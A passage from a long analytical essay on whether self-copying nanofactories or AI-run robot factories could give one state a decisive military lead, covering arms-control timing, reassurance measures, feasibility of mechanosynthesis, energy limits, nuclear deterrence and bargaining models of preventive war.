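Gubrud and Drexler disagree sharply about timing. Gubrud wanted controls in place before any confrontation because he thought a crisis would destroy them, while Drexler expects mounting danger to make controls possible. Drexler specifies that the turn to controls should come late but "before a crisis", and preparing the plans in advance, a diplomatic form of design-ahead, could save years. But with fast doubling, governments might have almost no time to act once the proof convinced them.

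Waiting could also remove the leader's reason to agree. An article in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, points out that some arms-control agreements rested partly on both sides accepting that they were roughly equal and equally vulnerable. A race that might give one side a lasting monopoly may offer no such basis. The uncertainty Drexler describes could replace that basis for a while, because a state that does not know whether it will win has a reason to insure itself against losing. Once the result was clear, the leader would no longer need insurance. The best time for an agreement is therefore while both sides still believe they could lose, but that may be well before the evidence is strong enough to change anyone's policy.

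### How a leader could reassure its rivals

If that moment passes and one state is clearly ahead, it may still want to persuade the others not to attack. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could do this if it seemed likely to gain a decisive strategic advantage from AI. The United States would keep its lead and promise only not to "trample" its adversaries, meaning it would not threaten their survival as countries.

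Such a promise is hard to believe for two reasons. A penalty that looks large today may be trivial to a state that has become overwhelmingly powerful, and the state's intentions may change because new leaders take office or power tempts the old ones. Sacrifices meant to show good intentions, such as scrapping an expensive weapon, do little to help, because an aggressive state would gladly make them too. It has even more to gain than a peaceful state from avoiding an attack until it is ready to dominate.

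A promise is more convincing if the state making it would lose something by breaking it. In Patell and Guest's main model, an aggressive state keeps its promise only if the penalty for breaking it is at least as large as what it would gain from domination. Damage to its reputation would probably not be enough. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and other countries might no longer be able to punish the United States.

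Patell and Guest think some modest measures could start soon. American officials could hold regular talks with adversaries, and the government could appoint people with a record of restraint. AI developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how their systems should behave. Congress could close the exceptions that let a president delay telling it about covert action. It could also require consultation before a first strike and fuller reports on secret weapons developed with AI. Patell and Guest doubt that any one of these measures would be enough, but think several together might be. Some could backfire by leading rivals to believe that such weapons were on the way.

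They describe stronger measures as speculative. In an escrow arrangement, the United States would keep many of its AI chips in a country it did not control and use them remotely. The host could seize or destroy the chips if the United States broke its promise. Another possibility is Drexler's active shields. A weapon that disables itself when it crosses a certain border would be simpler and harder to fool than one that has to judge who started a war. A third idea is an automatic penalty, such as cutting the power to important military data centres if sensors detect an American first strike. They consider arrangements like escrow among the more promising costly signals, because they impose a material loss and do not depend on anyone's outrage. But the loss might be too small, and a dominant state might take its property back.

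How much reassurance a rival needs depends on what it already believes. Suppose a rival thinks being trampled would be four times as bad as fighting a war now, so it attacks if it sees more than a 25 per cent chance of being trampled. If it is certain that the United States will gain a decisive advantage and sees a 60 per cent chance that the United States would abuse it, American promises have to lower that 60 per cent to 25. If the rival sees only a 50 per cent chance that the United States will gain the advantage, the promises have to lower the expected chance of abuse only to 50 per cent. This is why Patell and Guest think restraint could work in realistic conditions, although they consider it very difficult in the worst case.

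The same measures would be weaker for a state with nanofactories. Chips are useful in escrow because they are hard to replace, but a state that could make almost anything would lose little by forfeiting machinery. Patell and Guest suggest depositing things that would not become more abundant, such as prized historical artefacts, though the threat of losing these seems unlikely to deter a state from attempting world domination. Weapons that disable themselves at a border would reassure a neighbour only until the owner built new ones without the restriction, which might take a few days. The neighbour would therefore need to see what the factories were making, as it would under Gubrud's treaty.

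## How fast a lead could grow and whether nuclear deterrence would survive it

Most of these proposals would work poorly against a state that could build a new army in a few days. Sceptics doubt that any state could ever do this, and point out that such a state's enemies would still have their nuclear weapons.

### The dispute about feasibility

The chemist and Nobel laureate Richard Smalley made the best-known case against assemblers in a 2001 magazine article and in an exchange of letters with Drexler published in 2003. A chemical reaction involves perhaps a dozen atoms in a space about a nanometre (a billionth of a metre) across, and Smalley thought a machine would have to hold all of them to control the outcome. He argued that the machine's fingers would be too fat to fit, since they would also be made of atoms, and too sticky, since an atom that had bonded to a finger might not come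 off.

Drexler answered that his machines would have no such fingers. Enzymes and ribosomes bring molecules together in the right positions, and the molecules then react through ordinary chemistry. He thought a rigid machine could do the same in a vacuum. Smalley replied that enzymes need water, that nobody can make steel or a silicon crystal in water, and that Drexler had not shown what chemistry would replace that of enzymes.

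Official reviews did not settle the matter. The US National Research Council reviewed it in four pages in 2006. According to Open Philanthropy, the council's committee identified no specific flaw in Drexler's calculations but did not trust them as a forecast. It concluded that nobody could reliably predict the speed, error rate or energy efficiency of such a system, and recommended funding experiments. Doubling time depends on these quantities, so the committee's doubt would matter for an arms race even if the technology worked. Britain's Royal Society was more dismissive, saying it had seen no evidence in the scientific literature that such machines were possible.

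Two physicists had narrower doubts. Philip Moriarty thought the method would work only for a limited range of materials. Richard Jones could not see how anyone would get from soft machines, like those in living cells, to the hard ones Drexler wants, though he could not rule it out.

### What laboratories can do in late 2026

The most direct work comes from CBN Nano Technologies, an Ottawa company whose researchers include Freitas and Merkle. An ordinary scanning tunnelling microscope moves a sharp needle over a surface and detects atoms from a tiny current that crosses the gap. *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (2025) describes how CBN reversed this arrangement. Specially made molecules stand upright on one silicon surface, and a flat silicon chip moves above them. Each molecule serves as both the needle and the tool for building on the chip.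 The team used this method to pull single hydrogen atoms off the chip by mechanical force, without applying a voltage.

The next step was to add atoms. *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (Cowie, Deimert and colleagues, 2026) describes placing pairs of carbon atoms at chosen sites on a silicon chip, at four degrees above absolute zero. The researchers stripped two hydrogen atoms from the site, lowered the chip towards a tool carrying a carbon pair, and drew it back. The pair stayed on the chip in 184 of 197 attempts, or 93 per cent. Their largest pattern had nine pairs. They also inserted a second pair into one already in place, making a chain of four carbon atoms that stood higher above the surface.

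These results are a partial answer to Smalley, because one tool is enough to guide the reaction and chemists can adjust how sticky the tool is. In *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) found that on bare silicon the same kind of tool left its carbon behind only 54 per cent of the time and often pulled out a silicon atom instead. They then replaced the germanium atom that held the carbon with a carbon atom and shortened the tool's legs. The new tool removed silicon in all 163 trials, 100 of them at a warmer temperature of 77 degrees above absolute zero.

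That is still very far from a factory. At 93 per cent per step, a hundred-step structure would come out perfect about once in a thousand attempts, unless the machine could correct its mistakes. CBN's chemists make the tools by conventional methods, and each tool delivers its carbon only once. A nanofactory would have to reload its tools, and to copy itself it would also have to make them.

Speed is an even bigger problem. Oak Ridge National Laboratory has trained an AI system to push carbon monoxide molecules across a copper surface with the tip of a microscope. *Automated Construction of Artificial Lattice Structures with Designer Electronic States* (2025) describes how the system finds the molecules, assigns each one a destination and learns by trial and error how to move it. According to AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026), the system took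 25 hours and about 900 moves to arrange 37 molecules, and people still had to repair the tip occasionally. Each move took about a minute. Drexler's design calls for more than a million operations a second, at least 60 million times faster. A kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²⁵ atoms, so one microscope placing an atom a minute would take about 10²⁰ years to assemble it.

Drexler prefers to start with biological materials. He proposes a sort of 3D printer made of them that would work in liquid, move in steps of about a nanometre and later help to build harder machines. *Tools For Building Artificial Biological Nanostructures* (Bradford, Hutchings and colleagues, 2026) describes "little success" in making the hard machines people imagined in the 1980s, but much more progress with DNA and proteins. Widely available software now helps researchers fold DNA into designed shapes. AI has made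 protein design much more reliable, and *SeedProteo* (2025), from the Chinese company ByteDance, reports that for two medical targets, 70 to 80 per cent of its designs bound in laboratory tests. *De novo Design of All-atom Biomolecular Interactions with RFdiffusion3* presents a system that can design a protein together with the DNA it binds and runs about ten times faster than its predecessors.

Enzymes are harder to design than proteins that only bind to other molecules. *AI-Driven Enzyme Engineering* reports that many AI-designed enzymes collapse or misfold when researchers test them. Making DNA structures quickly and with few failures also remains difficult, according to *Unraveling the Folding Dynamics of DNA Origami Structures*. None of this work has produced a programmable machine that builds hard materials, so Jones's doubt still stands.

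### When it might arrive

In 2015 Drexler and Phoenix thought a decade might be enough to develop the technology, given substantial investment and agreement on how to proceed. The other experts Open Philanthropy consulted expected it to take longer. The decade has passed with little investment or agreement. Well-directed work was probably receiving only $10 million to $100 million a year.

A rough forecast from 2022 gave a 4 to 5 per cent chance that technology of this power would arrive by 2040, and a 1 to 2 per cent chance that it would do so before AI transformed the economy. It also gave a 20 to 70 per cent chance that the technology is possible at all and, if it is, a median arrival date of 2110. These were one person's guesses, and the forecaster called them very unstable.

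AI-driven research should raise the estimate for 2040. Most of that 4 to 5 per cent already depended on AI doing much of the work, and AI has since begun to prove long-standing conjectures and write most of the code at leading AI companies. Anyone who expects AI to take over scientific research in the next few years could now reasonably choose a figure well above 5 per cent. But the case for a higher figure rests more on progress in AI than on progress in building with atoms. AI has made protein design faster and relieved people of tedious microscope work, but it has not yet removed the obstacles of speed, errors and self-copying.

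### What would slow the doubling

Even if nanofactories worked as Drexler hopes, they would need energy. Suppose a kilogram of machinery takes 50 megajoules to build, roughly the electricity needed to smelt a kilogram of aluminium. The table shows how much power a million tonnes of machinery would use while copying itself once.

| Doubling time | Power needed | Rough comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 seconds | 5,000 gigawatts | One and a half times the world's electricity output |
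| 3 days | 190 gigawatts | Two-fifths of American electricity output |
| 1 month | 19 gigawatts | Nineteen large nuclear reactors |
| 1 year | 1.6 gigawatts | One large power station |

A state that set aside ten gigawatts for the purpose could double its machinery every 10,000 seconds only until it had about 2,000 tonnes, which would take 58 hours starting from one kilogram. After that, the power supply would limit production to about 17,000 tonnes a day. That is the weight of an aircraft carrier every six days, so the technology would still be dangerous. But the limit would stop the lead from growing. Once both reached full production, a rival with the same power supply that started a day late would stay about 17,000 tonnes behind while both stockpiles kept growing. Ten days into full production, the leader would have only about a tenth more than the rival.

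The factories could make their own power stations, but these would take time to generate the energy used to make them. If a square metre of solar panel weighed one kilogram and produced 40 watts on average, it would take two weeks to generate the energy needed to make another. A state that put all this energy into new panels could double its supply in about ten days. Panels a tenth as heavy would cut that to a day, while panels as heavy as today's would take more than three months. Living things that depend on sunlight can also grow more slowly than those supplied with food. Some bacteria double in 20 minutes in a rich broth, but duckweed needs a day or two in sunlight.

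Nearly all the energy would end up as heat. Drexler's calculations include a cooling system that removes about 100 kilowatts from a cubic centimetre, as much heat as forty electric kettles produce. That heat would then have to leave the site. If the factories in the first row of the table were cooled by boiling water, they would use roughly the entire flow of the Rhine.

Raw material is less of a problem. Carbon is plentiful, since the world mines about a million tonnes of coal every hour. But a nanofactory would need carbon as particular, very pure molecules. A state would have to build plants to make those molecules, and early nanofactories might be unable to build the plants.

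The slowest steps may come after production. AI might shorten design work from years to days and use simulations to speed up testing and training. But a sea drone travelling at 10 kilometres an hour would still need three weeks to cover 5,000 kilometres.

### Factories run by AI and robots

Ordinary factories could also copy themselves if AI and robots did all the work. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) estimates how fast, using American government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others. Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, assumes that AI can do any work people can but that production methods stay as they were in 2017. If the automated economy put all its output into expanding itself, it could double about once a year. Allowing for the time it takes to build things, it would still double in well under two years.

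The main reason for such fast growth is reinvestment. Today people consume about four-fifths of what they produce, since extra factories are useless without workers to run them. An economy that could make its own workers could reinvest almost all its output. Even if it reinvested only half, it would double in size every 20 months. Making the robots ten times more expensive would barely change that doubling time, because robots would account for only a small share of output.

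Binder expects growth to be slower at first, with total output taking several years to double, because the world has few robots and few of the machine tools that make them. Electricity generation would double in about four years and again in another two. Giving up fossil fuels would also slow the later economy, to a doubling time closer to two years.

Forethought, a research group in Oxford, reached a similar figure in its 2025 work on what it also calls an industrial explosion. It estimated that robot factories using existing physical technology could copy themselves in about a year, and that nanotechnology might eventually cut this to days or weeks. The second estimate is much more speculative because it is based on how quickly industries have improved with experience and how quickly living things reproduce, while the first is based on machines people already know how to build.

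Both estimates depend on AI being able to replace human workers completely. Binder argues that if AI could not do one task in twenty, workers freed from the other tasks could move to that one, and production could grow twentyfold before labour ran short. This is plausible if the task is easy to learn, but less so if it takes years of training.

### What slower doubling does to a lead

Under the delay formula, a state that starts a time t late falls behind by a factor of 2^(t/d). The results are much less alarming at these speeds. "Growth over" again means that the leader would have run short of materials and energy before the other side began.

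| Doubling time | One week late | One month late | One year late | Two years late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 5 to 1 | 1,000 to 1 | growth over | growth over |
| 1 month | 1.2 to 1 | 2 to 1 | 4,000 to 1 | growth over |
| 1 year | 1.01 to 1 | 1.06 to 1 | 2 to 1 | 4 to 1 |
| 2 years | no real gap | 1.03 to 1 | 1.4 to 1 | 2 to 1 |
| 4 years | no real gap | 1.01 to 1 | 1.2 to 1 | 1.4 to 1 |

If production doubled every year, a government that spent a month deciding what to do would fall only 6 per cent behind, so a rival that started in secret during a crisis would gain almost nothing. A long head start would still matter. Binder warns that a two-year lead would give a state four times its rival's production, but that figure assumes the fastest doubling time. With a 20-month doubling time the ratio would be 2.3 to 1, and in the early years, when electricity takes four years to double,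 it might be closer to 1.4 to 1.

The formula also assumes that both sides start with equally large industries. China's manufacturing output is more than one and a half times that of the United States, so if output doubled every year, a one-year American head start would bring the two countries roughly level.

Being ahead in AI might not produce a long head start. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that progress may come in many small steps, none of them decisive. For example, a state at level 30 might dominate a rival at level 15 but not one at level 29. A follower can also learn from the leader's products or steal its models. Security experts rank protection against theft from one to five, where five would stop the best-equipped governments. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put AI companies at two or three. Aschenbrenner thought a lead of mere months could be decisive, but the leader would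 have to gain many levels in that time before anyone could copy it.

### Whether a lead would defeat a nuclear power

A state with a thousandfold lead in factories would still face all of its enemy's warheads. Patell and Guest point out that a state has a decisive advantage only if it can reduce the harm it expects from retaliation below a disastrous level. They think this would require several demanding technical conditions to hold at once, and they cite a forthcoming analysis by Coates, who considers it unlikely that powerful AI alone would be enough.

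What counts as disastrous is partly a political judgement. In the 1960s the American defence secretary Robert McNamara thought deterring the Soviet Union required being able to kill at least a fifth of its people and destroy half its industry. A much smaller threat would probably deter most governments, perhaps the prospect of losing one or two cities.

**Submarines.** Missile submarines are the hardest nuclear forces to find, because seawater quickly absorbs light and radio waves. If a sensor could detect a submarine a kilometre away, covering all the oceans would take about 115 million sensors. If each weighed a kilogram, the factories with ten gigawatts of power could make them in a week. No present industry could do that. Delivering them would take several more weeks. In waters the other side patrols, its navy could destroy the sensors, jam them or confuse them with decoys. Russia and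 China can keep their submarines close to home, where intruders are easier to attack. The sensors' arrival would also warn the other side that something was wrong.

The attacker would then have to destroy every submarine almost simultaneously. If ten were at sea and the attacker had a 95 per cent chance of destroying each before it could fire, the chance of destroying all ten would be only 60 per cent. To raise that to 90 per cent, the attacker would need a 99 per cent chance against each one. A single American submarine carries about 90 warheads.

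**Mobile missiles.** Russia and China also put missiles on trucks. During the 1991 Gulf War, American analysts could not confirm that aircraft had destroyed any of Iraq's mobile Scud launchers. Satellites, drones and AI have made such searches much easier since then, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry that AI could soon reveal the positions of both mobile missiles and submarines. But a launcher driving at 40 kilometres an hour can move up to 20 kilometres in the half hour a missile takes to arrive. The attacker would have to follow it continuously or have weapons nearby. Gubrud's insect-sized devices could do both if they reached the launcher unnoticed, so they threaten these missiles more than any number of extra factories would.

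**Missile defence.** An attacker whose first strike missed a few warheads would need to shoot them down after launch. The United States has 44 land-based interceptors to protect its territory from long-range missiles, and intends them for a small attack by a country such as North Korea. Cheap production would end the shortage of interceptors. Drexler's example of ten independent attempts to intercept each missile implies a 99 per cent chance of stopping all the warheads in a ten-warhead attack.

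However, the interception attempts would probably not be independent. If there were a 10 per cent chance that the enemy's decoys would fool every interceptor, the probability of stopping all ten could not rise much above 90 per cent, however many interceptors the factories built. The defender could find out whether the decoys worked only in a real war. Its enemy could also use cruise missiles or smuggled bombs, which a defence against ballistic missiles would not stop.

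**Command systems.** The attacker might instead try to stop anyone from ordering retaliation. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think fast autonomous weapons could knock out command centres. Nuclear powers have prepared for this. Each British prime minister writes letters telling submarine commanders what to do if the government is destroyed, and the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to pass on launch orders if its leaders were dead. These arrangements make retaliation more certain but also make accidental war more likely, especially if governments respond to new threats by giving commanders or machines more freedom to launch.

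Some nuclear powers are more vulnerable than others. China had about 600 warheads in 2025, far fewer than Russia, and its submarines are noisier than American ones. It has built more than 300 new missile silos, but an attacker would know where they are. A country with a few dozen warheads and no submarines could lose its deterrent much sooner. However, any of these states could scatter its launchers within days of becoming alarmed, and those with submarines could send more to sea just as quickly. Building new weapons would take far longer.

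### What the alarm requires

The strongest version of the warning holds only if the machinery doubles quickly. To get ten times as much machinery as an equal rival, a state must start 3.3 doubling times earlier. If the rival takes a month to notice and respond, the machinery must double in nine days or less. If the rival takes a year, doubling every three and a half months is enough. Drexler's figure is far shorter than either of these times, and a nanofactory with a three-day doubling time would also be fast enough in both cases, as long as its energy supply kept up. Robot factories that double every year or two would be too slow in either case, though they could still upset the balance of power over a decade.

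The warning also holds only if the attacker can destroy almost all of its victim's nuclear forces. Suppose a country has 500 usable warheads and a surprise attack destroys 98 per cent of them, leaving ten. If missile defence has a 90 per cent chance of stopping each one, there is about a 65 per cent chance that at least one gets through. To reduce that to about 10 per cent, the defence would need a 99 per cent chance of stopping each warhead, and no flaw that could let several through at once.

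Factories alone would not enable a state to destroy a rival's nuclear forces in a first strike. The attacker would also need better sensors and time to put them in place, and it would have to rely on weapons never tested in war. If its manufacturing capacity doubled every three days, a state might have the materials for such an attack within two or three months, but its leaders would still have to trust their lives to an untested plan. A rival might be less sceptical that the plan would work, since it could not inspect the plan and would suffer most if it succeeded.

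## Why a state might attack before a rival overtakes it

A government has a motive to attack a rival that it expects will soon be able to disarm it. But a war would harm both sides, and the rival could offer large concessions to prevent one. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) asked why two rational governments would fight when they could agree on the likely result in advance and avoid the harm.

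### Why war is a puzzle

Suppose two states have to divide $100, and either can go to war instead, at a cost of $20 to each. If each has an even chance of winning the whole sum, war is worth $30 to each on average. Any division that gives each state more than $30 is therefore better for both than fighting. The more a war would cost, the more such divisions there are.

The result assumes that leaders do not enjoy gambling with their country's survival and that the states can divide whatever they are disputing. Fearon thinks they usually can, because they can add payments to a deal or trade one issue for another.

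Bargaining can still fail if the two sides disagree about who would win. If each is certain of victory, each expects war to be worth $80, and no division of $100 will satisfy both. It is hard to settle the disagreement by sharing information, because each side has a reason to exaggerate its strength, and a state that explains how it would win may help its enemy stop it. This problem would be severe with design-ahead, since a government could hardly prove that its weapon designs were good without revealing them.

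### How a shift in power breaks the bargain

Two states that agree about their relative strength may still fight if that strength is about to change, because the rising state cannot credibly promise restraint. This commitment problem can arise even if the rising state is not especially aggressive. In Fearon's account, the declining state attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, not necessarily an invasion. It would have no reason to fight now if it could commit to fighting later rather than giving way, but that promise would not be credible either.

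A simple example has two stages. Let the present be worth 1 and the whole future be worth F. The declining state would win a war now with probability p, and a later war with probability q. A war would cost it c₀ now or c₁ later, and the winner would take everything from then on. The most its rival can offer today is the whole of the present. Later, the rival will offer only just enough to make war not worthwhile, which is qF − c₁. The declining state therefore attacks if

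p(1 + F) − c₀ > 1 + qF − c₁

Suppose p is 0.6, both costs are 0.5, and F is 9, the total weight of all future periods if each counts for nine-tenths as much as the one before. If q falls to 0.4, attacking is worth 5.5 and waiting only 4.1, so the state attacks even though its rival has offered everything it can give today. If q falls only to 0.58, waiting is worth 5.72 and peace holds. The state attacks if q falls below about 0.56, so with costs this low, a loss of between four and five percentage points is enough to cause a war.

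If c₀ rises to 3 because the rival could retaliate with nuclear weapons, attacking is worth only 3. The state then accepts its decline even when q falls to 0.4, and would attack only if q fell below about 0.28.

The state holds off in this example because a war now would do much more damage than a war later. If a later war would also do damage of 3, the rival could then demand more, so waiting would be worth 1.6 and the state would attack. Equal damage now and later cancels out unless it is so great that the state would rather surrender the whole future than fight. In the example this happens when c₀ reaches 5, half of everything at stake. A full nuclear exchange would surely be that bad, but a government might persuade itself that a limited strike on a laboratory would not be. The example also gives the rival all the bargaining power. A rival that would itself suffer in a later nuclear war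 might settle for less.

### Why speed matters

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives a general rule for when such bargains fail. War follows if power shifts by more, between one round of bargaining and the next, than the two states would save by not fighting. In his version of Fearon's model, if the states care enough about the future, they fight when

Δ(1 − d) > d

where Δ is the change in the chance of winning and d is the share of the prize that war would destroy. If war would destroy a tenth of the prize, the shift has to exceed 11 percentage points. If war would destroy half, no shift is large enough.

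A slow decline is easier to manage because the rising state can compensate its rival a little at a time. To apply this to factories that copy themselves, suppose two equally strong states can revise their bargain once a month and only one of them has such factories. Suppose also, as a crude simplification, that each state's chance of winning a war equals its share of their combined machinery.

| Doubling time | Its chance of winning after a month | Shift in percentage points | Share of the prize war must destroy to keep the peace |
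|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 51 per cent | 1.4 | 1.4 per cent |
| 1 month | 67 per cent | 17 | 14 per cent |
| 3 days | 99.9 per cent | 50 | 33 per cent |

With a one-year doubling time, almost any war would do more harm than a month of decline, so both sides have good reason to keep talking. But if the doubling time is three days, only a very destructive war is worse than waiting. Nuclear weapons could make a war that destructive, so it matters a great deal whether they would survive a first strike.

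A rising state can also make itself safer by giving away some of its new strength. Fearon notes that European powers that gained territory sometimes let their rivals make matching gains, which reduced the rivals' incentive to attack. Nanofactories would be unusually easy to share. A state that gave its rival half of its machines would set itself back by only one doubling. But it would also give up its whole lead, and few governments that had won a race would do that. It would also have to admit that it had the machines before it could offer any.

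Powell also describes how war can start without a shift in power. A state may decide that guarding against a rival forever would cost more than trying to eliminate the threat once. Cheap production would lower the price of weapons, but a government might still find it intolerable to spend decades watching for an attack that could come within hours.

### First strikes and the fear of surprise

Fearon compares states that could gain from striking first to two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than fight a duel. Neither can trust the other to keep a truce because there is no sheriff to enforce it.

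Powell shows that the advantage of striking first creates the same kind of commitment problem. A state that decides not to attack immediately shifts power to its enemy by giving it the chance to strike first. If the attacker would win 60 per cent of the time, whichever side attacked, peace would hold only if war destroyed at least 17 per cent or so of the prize. Surprise might matter far more in Gubrud's mixed fleets, where the attacker might win 95 per cent of the time and war would have to destroy about 47 per cent of the prize to prevent an attack.

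Fearon doubts that an advantage this large has often caused a war by itself. European leaders greatly overrated the benefits of attacking first in July 1914, but they had already been at peace for years with the same weapons. He thinks such advantages more often leave less room for agreement and so make other disputes more dangerous. This is somewhat reassuring about weapons that governments know well, but less so about fleets that no government has faced before.

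Thomas Schelling described a different danger, which he called the reciprocal fear of surprise attack, in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). In his example, a householder goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would be content for the burglar to leave, but either may shoot because he thinks the other is afraid too and about to shoot first.

Suppose peace is worth 10 to each of two states and a successful surprise attack is worth 8. A state taken by surprise gets minus 20, and if both attack at once, each gets minus 6. Neither wants to attack a rival that will hold back. But each will attack if it sees more than a one-in-eight chance that the other is about to. Each knows this about its rival, so a false alarm on one side can alarm the other.

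Two states with a commitment problem may fight even if they understand each other perfectly. In Schelling's case, both states would keep the peace if each were sure the other would too. A hotline, slower weapons or an extra hour to check a radar screen might therefore prevent war in his case, but these measures would not stop a rival from doubling its factories.

Some theorists think the danger Schelling described is exaggerated. According to Fearon, Powell argued in 1989 that rational adversaries would not fall into such a spiral, and Fearon doubts that mutual fear alone would keep two states from talking their way out of it. Both objections are stronger for governments with days to talk than for machines that must decide in a fraction of a second whether a surprise attack has begun.

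### Hidden programmes

Fearon's rising state becomes stronger without choosing to, as a country does when its population grows. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro pointed out in *Known Unknowns* (2014) that a government usually chooses whether to build a new weapon. If its rivals can see the programme and would attack to stop it, the government can foresee the attack and has no reason to start. If the weapon would shift power too little to be worth a war, the government can build it openly and its rivals will tolerate it. In their model neither case leads to war, however large or sudden the shift would have been.

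War comes mainly from uncertainty about programmes that a state might be hiding. A government may gamble that it can finish a programme in secret. Because rivals cannot tell which states are doing this, they may attack one that has built nothing, as the United States did when it invaded Iraq in 2003.

The earlier figures show how much suspicion would be enough to make a state attack. Suppose the worried state now has a 60 per cent share of everything, in line with its strength. If the balance of power holds, peace is worth 6 to it. If its rival is secretly building the weapon, peace is worth only 3.7, because its share will shrink later. An attack is worth 5.5, so it attacks if it sees more than about a 22 per cent chance of a secret programme, even if the programme probably does not exist. If it lost 1.5 by attacking instead of 0.5, it would need to be about 65 per cent sure that the programme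 existed.

### How well the theory fits a general-purpose factory

A nanofactory programme is a poor match for the weapons programme in Debs and Monteiro's model, because a country that gave up nanofactories would lose cheap houses, medicines and solar panels as well as weapons. A threat that would stop a nuclear programme might therefore not be enough to stop a nanofactory programme.

Rivals that found a nanofactory would have no proof that its owner meant to make weapons. In Fearon's model this makes little difference, because the declining state worries about how strong its rival will become, whatever the rival now intends. In practice it would matter more. An attack would be politically harder because the government would have to explain to its allies, voters and pilots why it was bombing a machine that made solar panels.

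Nobody would know the technology's military effect in advance either. Suppose a state thinks the technology will either leave the balance alone or cut its chance of winning a later war from 60 per cent to 10 per cent. When war costs 0.5 at either stage, as in the first version of the example, a 9 per cent chance of the bad outcome is enough to make the state attack. If attacking now costs 3, that chance must be 64 per cent. Governments that fear nuclear retaliation can therefore tolerate much more uncertainty without attacking than those that expect to lose little by striking.

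Either kind of government may also prefer to wait for better evidence, but if doubling is fast, that evidence might come too late to act on.

Another weakness of the basic model is that it treats victory as final. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) criticise theories of this kind for not explaining how fighting solves the commitment problem unless it destroys one side. A country whose laboratories are bombed still has its scientists and most of its knowledge, so a few years later the attacker will face the same choice again. Suppose that, in the example, an attack kept the attacker's chance of winning at 60 per cent instead of 40 for only a third of the future. The attacker would gain 0.6, which is too little to justify a war that costs 3.

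The rising state's advantage may not last either. Patell and Guest point out that rivals who expect to catch up need reassurance only until they do. In the first version of the example, the declining state would choose peace if its weakness would last less than two-ninths of the future. This argument is weaker if the leader could use its temporary advantage to stop anyone else from catching up.

### What analysts expect over AI

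The closest recent assessments are about advanced AI, and they differ widely on how likely a preventive attack is. Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and colleagues, whose sabotage scheme assumes that rivals will act, at the high end and a RAND study at the low end. The working paper version of that study, Burdette and Demelash's *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, identifies the conditions that make preventive war more or less likely and applies them to AGI. Another version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, examines three scenarios and judges the probability of war to be low in absolute terms. It finds that a state is relatively more likely to attack to keep its own AGI monopoly than to prevent a rival's.

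In the two-stage model, a monopolist might have a 95 per cent chance of winning a war now but only an even chance once its rival catches up. With both costs at 0.5, attacking is worth 9 to the monopolist and waiting is worth at most 5, so it does better by attacking. A state that is still behind cannot win so easily. This suggests that with atomically precise manufacturing, the owner of the first nanofactory would be the more likely aggressor, bombing other countries' laboratories to keep its lead.

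Rendall and colleagues accept that states have fought preventive wars, but give several reasons to doubt that they would do so over AI. Leaders have no experience of superintelligence and may dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not be enough to stop a rival's programme. The two leading countries, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either starting a war over activity that looks harmless.

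They also give reasons for worry. The United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and a government might do so again if it could see that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, so a race could make the existing quarrel over the island more dangerous. Their point about science fiction probably applies less and less to AI, since they quote President Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Few leaders talk about nanofactories that way, so disbelief is likely to protect atomically precise manufacturing from attack for longer.

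*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) is a collection of papers from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania. In it, Karl Mueller, one of the RAND critics of the sabotage scheme, argues that stability depends less on what AGI can do than on what leaders believe it can do. He also thinks China might not want to attack, because it might prefer to let the Americans develop AGI first, then copy their work and use it better. China might also doubt that Washington could control AGI built by a private company. Patell and Guest cite some evidence that China would not doubt this, since Chinese military researchers have treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, a private AI laboratory, as part of American state power.

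If beliefs matter this much, warnings about a decisive technology may make an attack more likely. Import AI, a newsletter on AI research, describes this as a trap for people who advise governments, who can either tell leaders how powerful AI may become and perhaps frighten them into war, or say little and hope that events turn out well. Rendall and colleagues observe that silence is also dangerous, because leaders who think superintelligence is a fantasy will take too little care to keep it under control.

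In the first paper in the RAND collection, Sarah Kreps thinks the worst period may be a long one before AGI arrives, when states are unsure what their rivals have. She suggests that a faster and more open race could be safer. This fits Debs and Monteiro's finding that uncertainty is the main cause of preventive war, as long as the race really is open. By contrast, Miles Brundage sees speed itself as the danger because it makes developers careless. He also warns that a state might feel it had to strike first if it believed a rival was close to neutralising its nuclear deterrent.

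The online essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* uses Fearon's 1995 theory to argue that there is a significant risk of war before any one state has superintelligence, mainly because of the commitment problem. Fearon is less worried in his own paper in the RAND collection. He thinks nuclear powers can keep their forces safe enough that AI would not shift power nearly as far as those in the race expect. He considers a planned first strike unlikely, partly because few leaders would gain enough to justify the risk.

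He is more worried about an intense crisis or the first days of a war, when each side fears that the other is about to strike. Better technology for finding and hitting nuclear forces could increase that fear even if it never made a successful first strike possible. A report that a rival had started up its nanofactories might increase it too, whether or not the report was true.

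## What states did when a rival was about to gain a decisive weapon

Since 1900, several governments have seen a rival come close to acquiring a weapon that might end their own advantage. Most discussed attacking but did not. Those that did attack nuclear programmes targeted countries without nuclear weapons, and the attacks usually delayed the programmes without ending them.

### Britain and the German fleet

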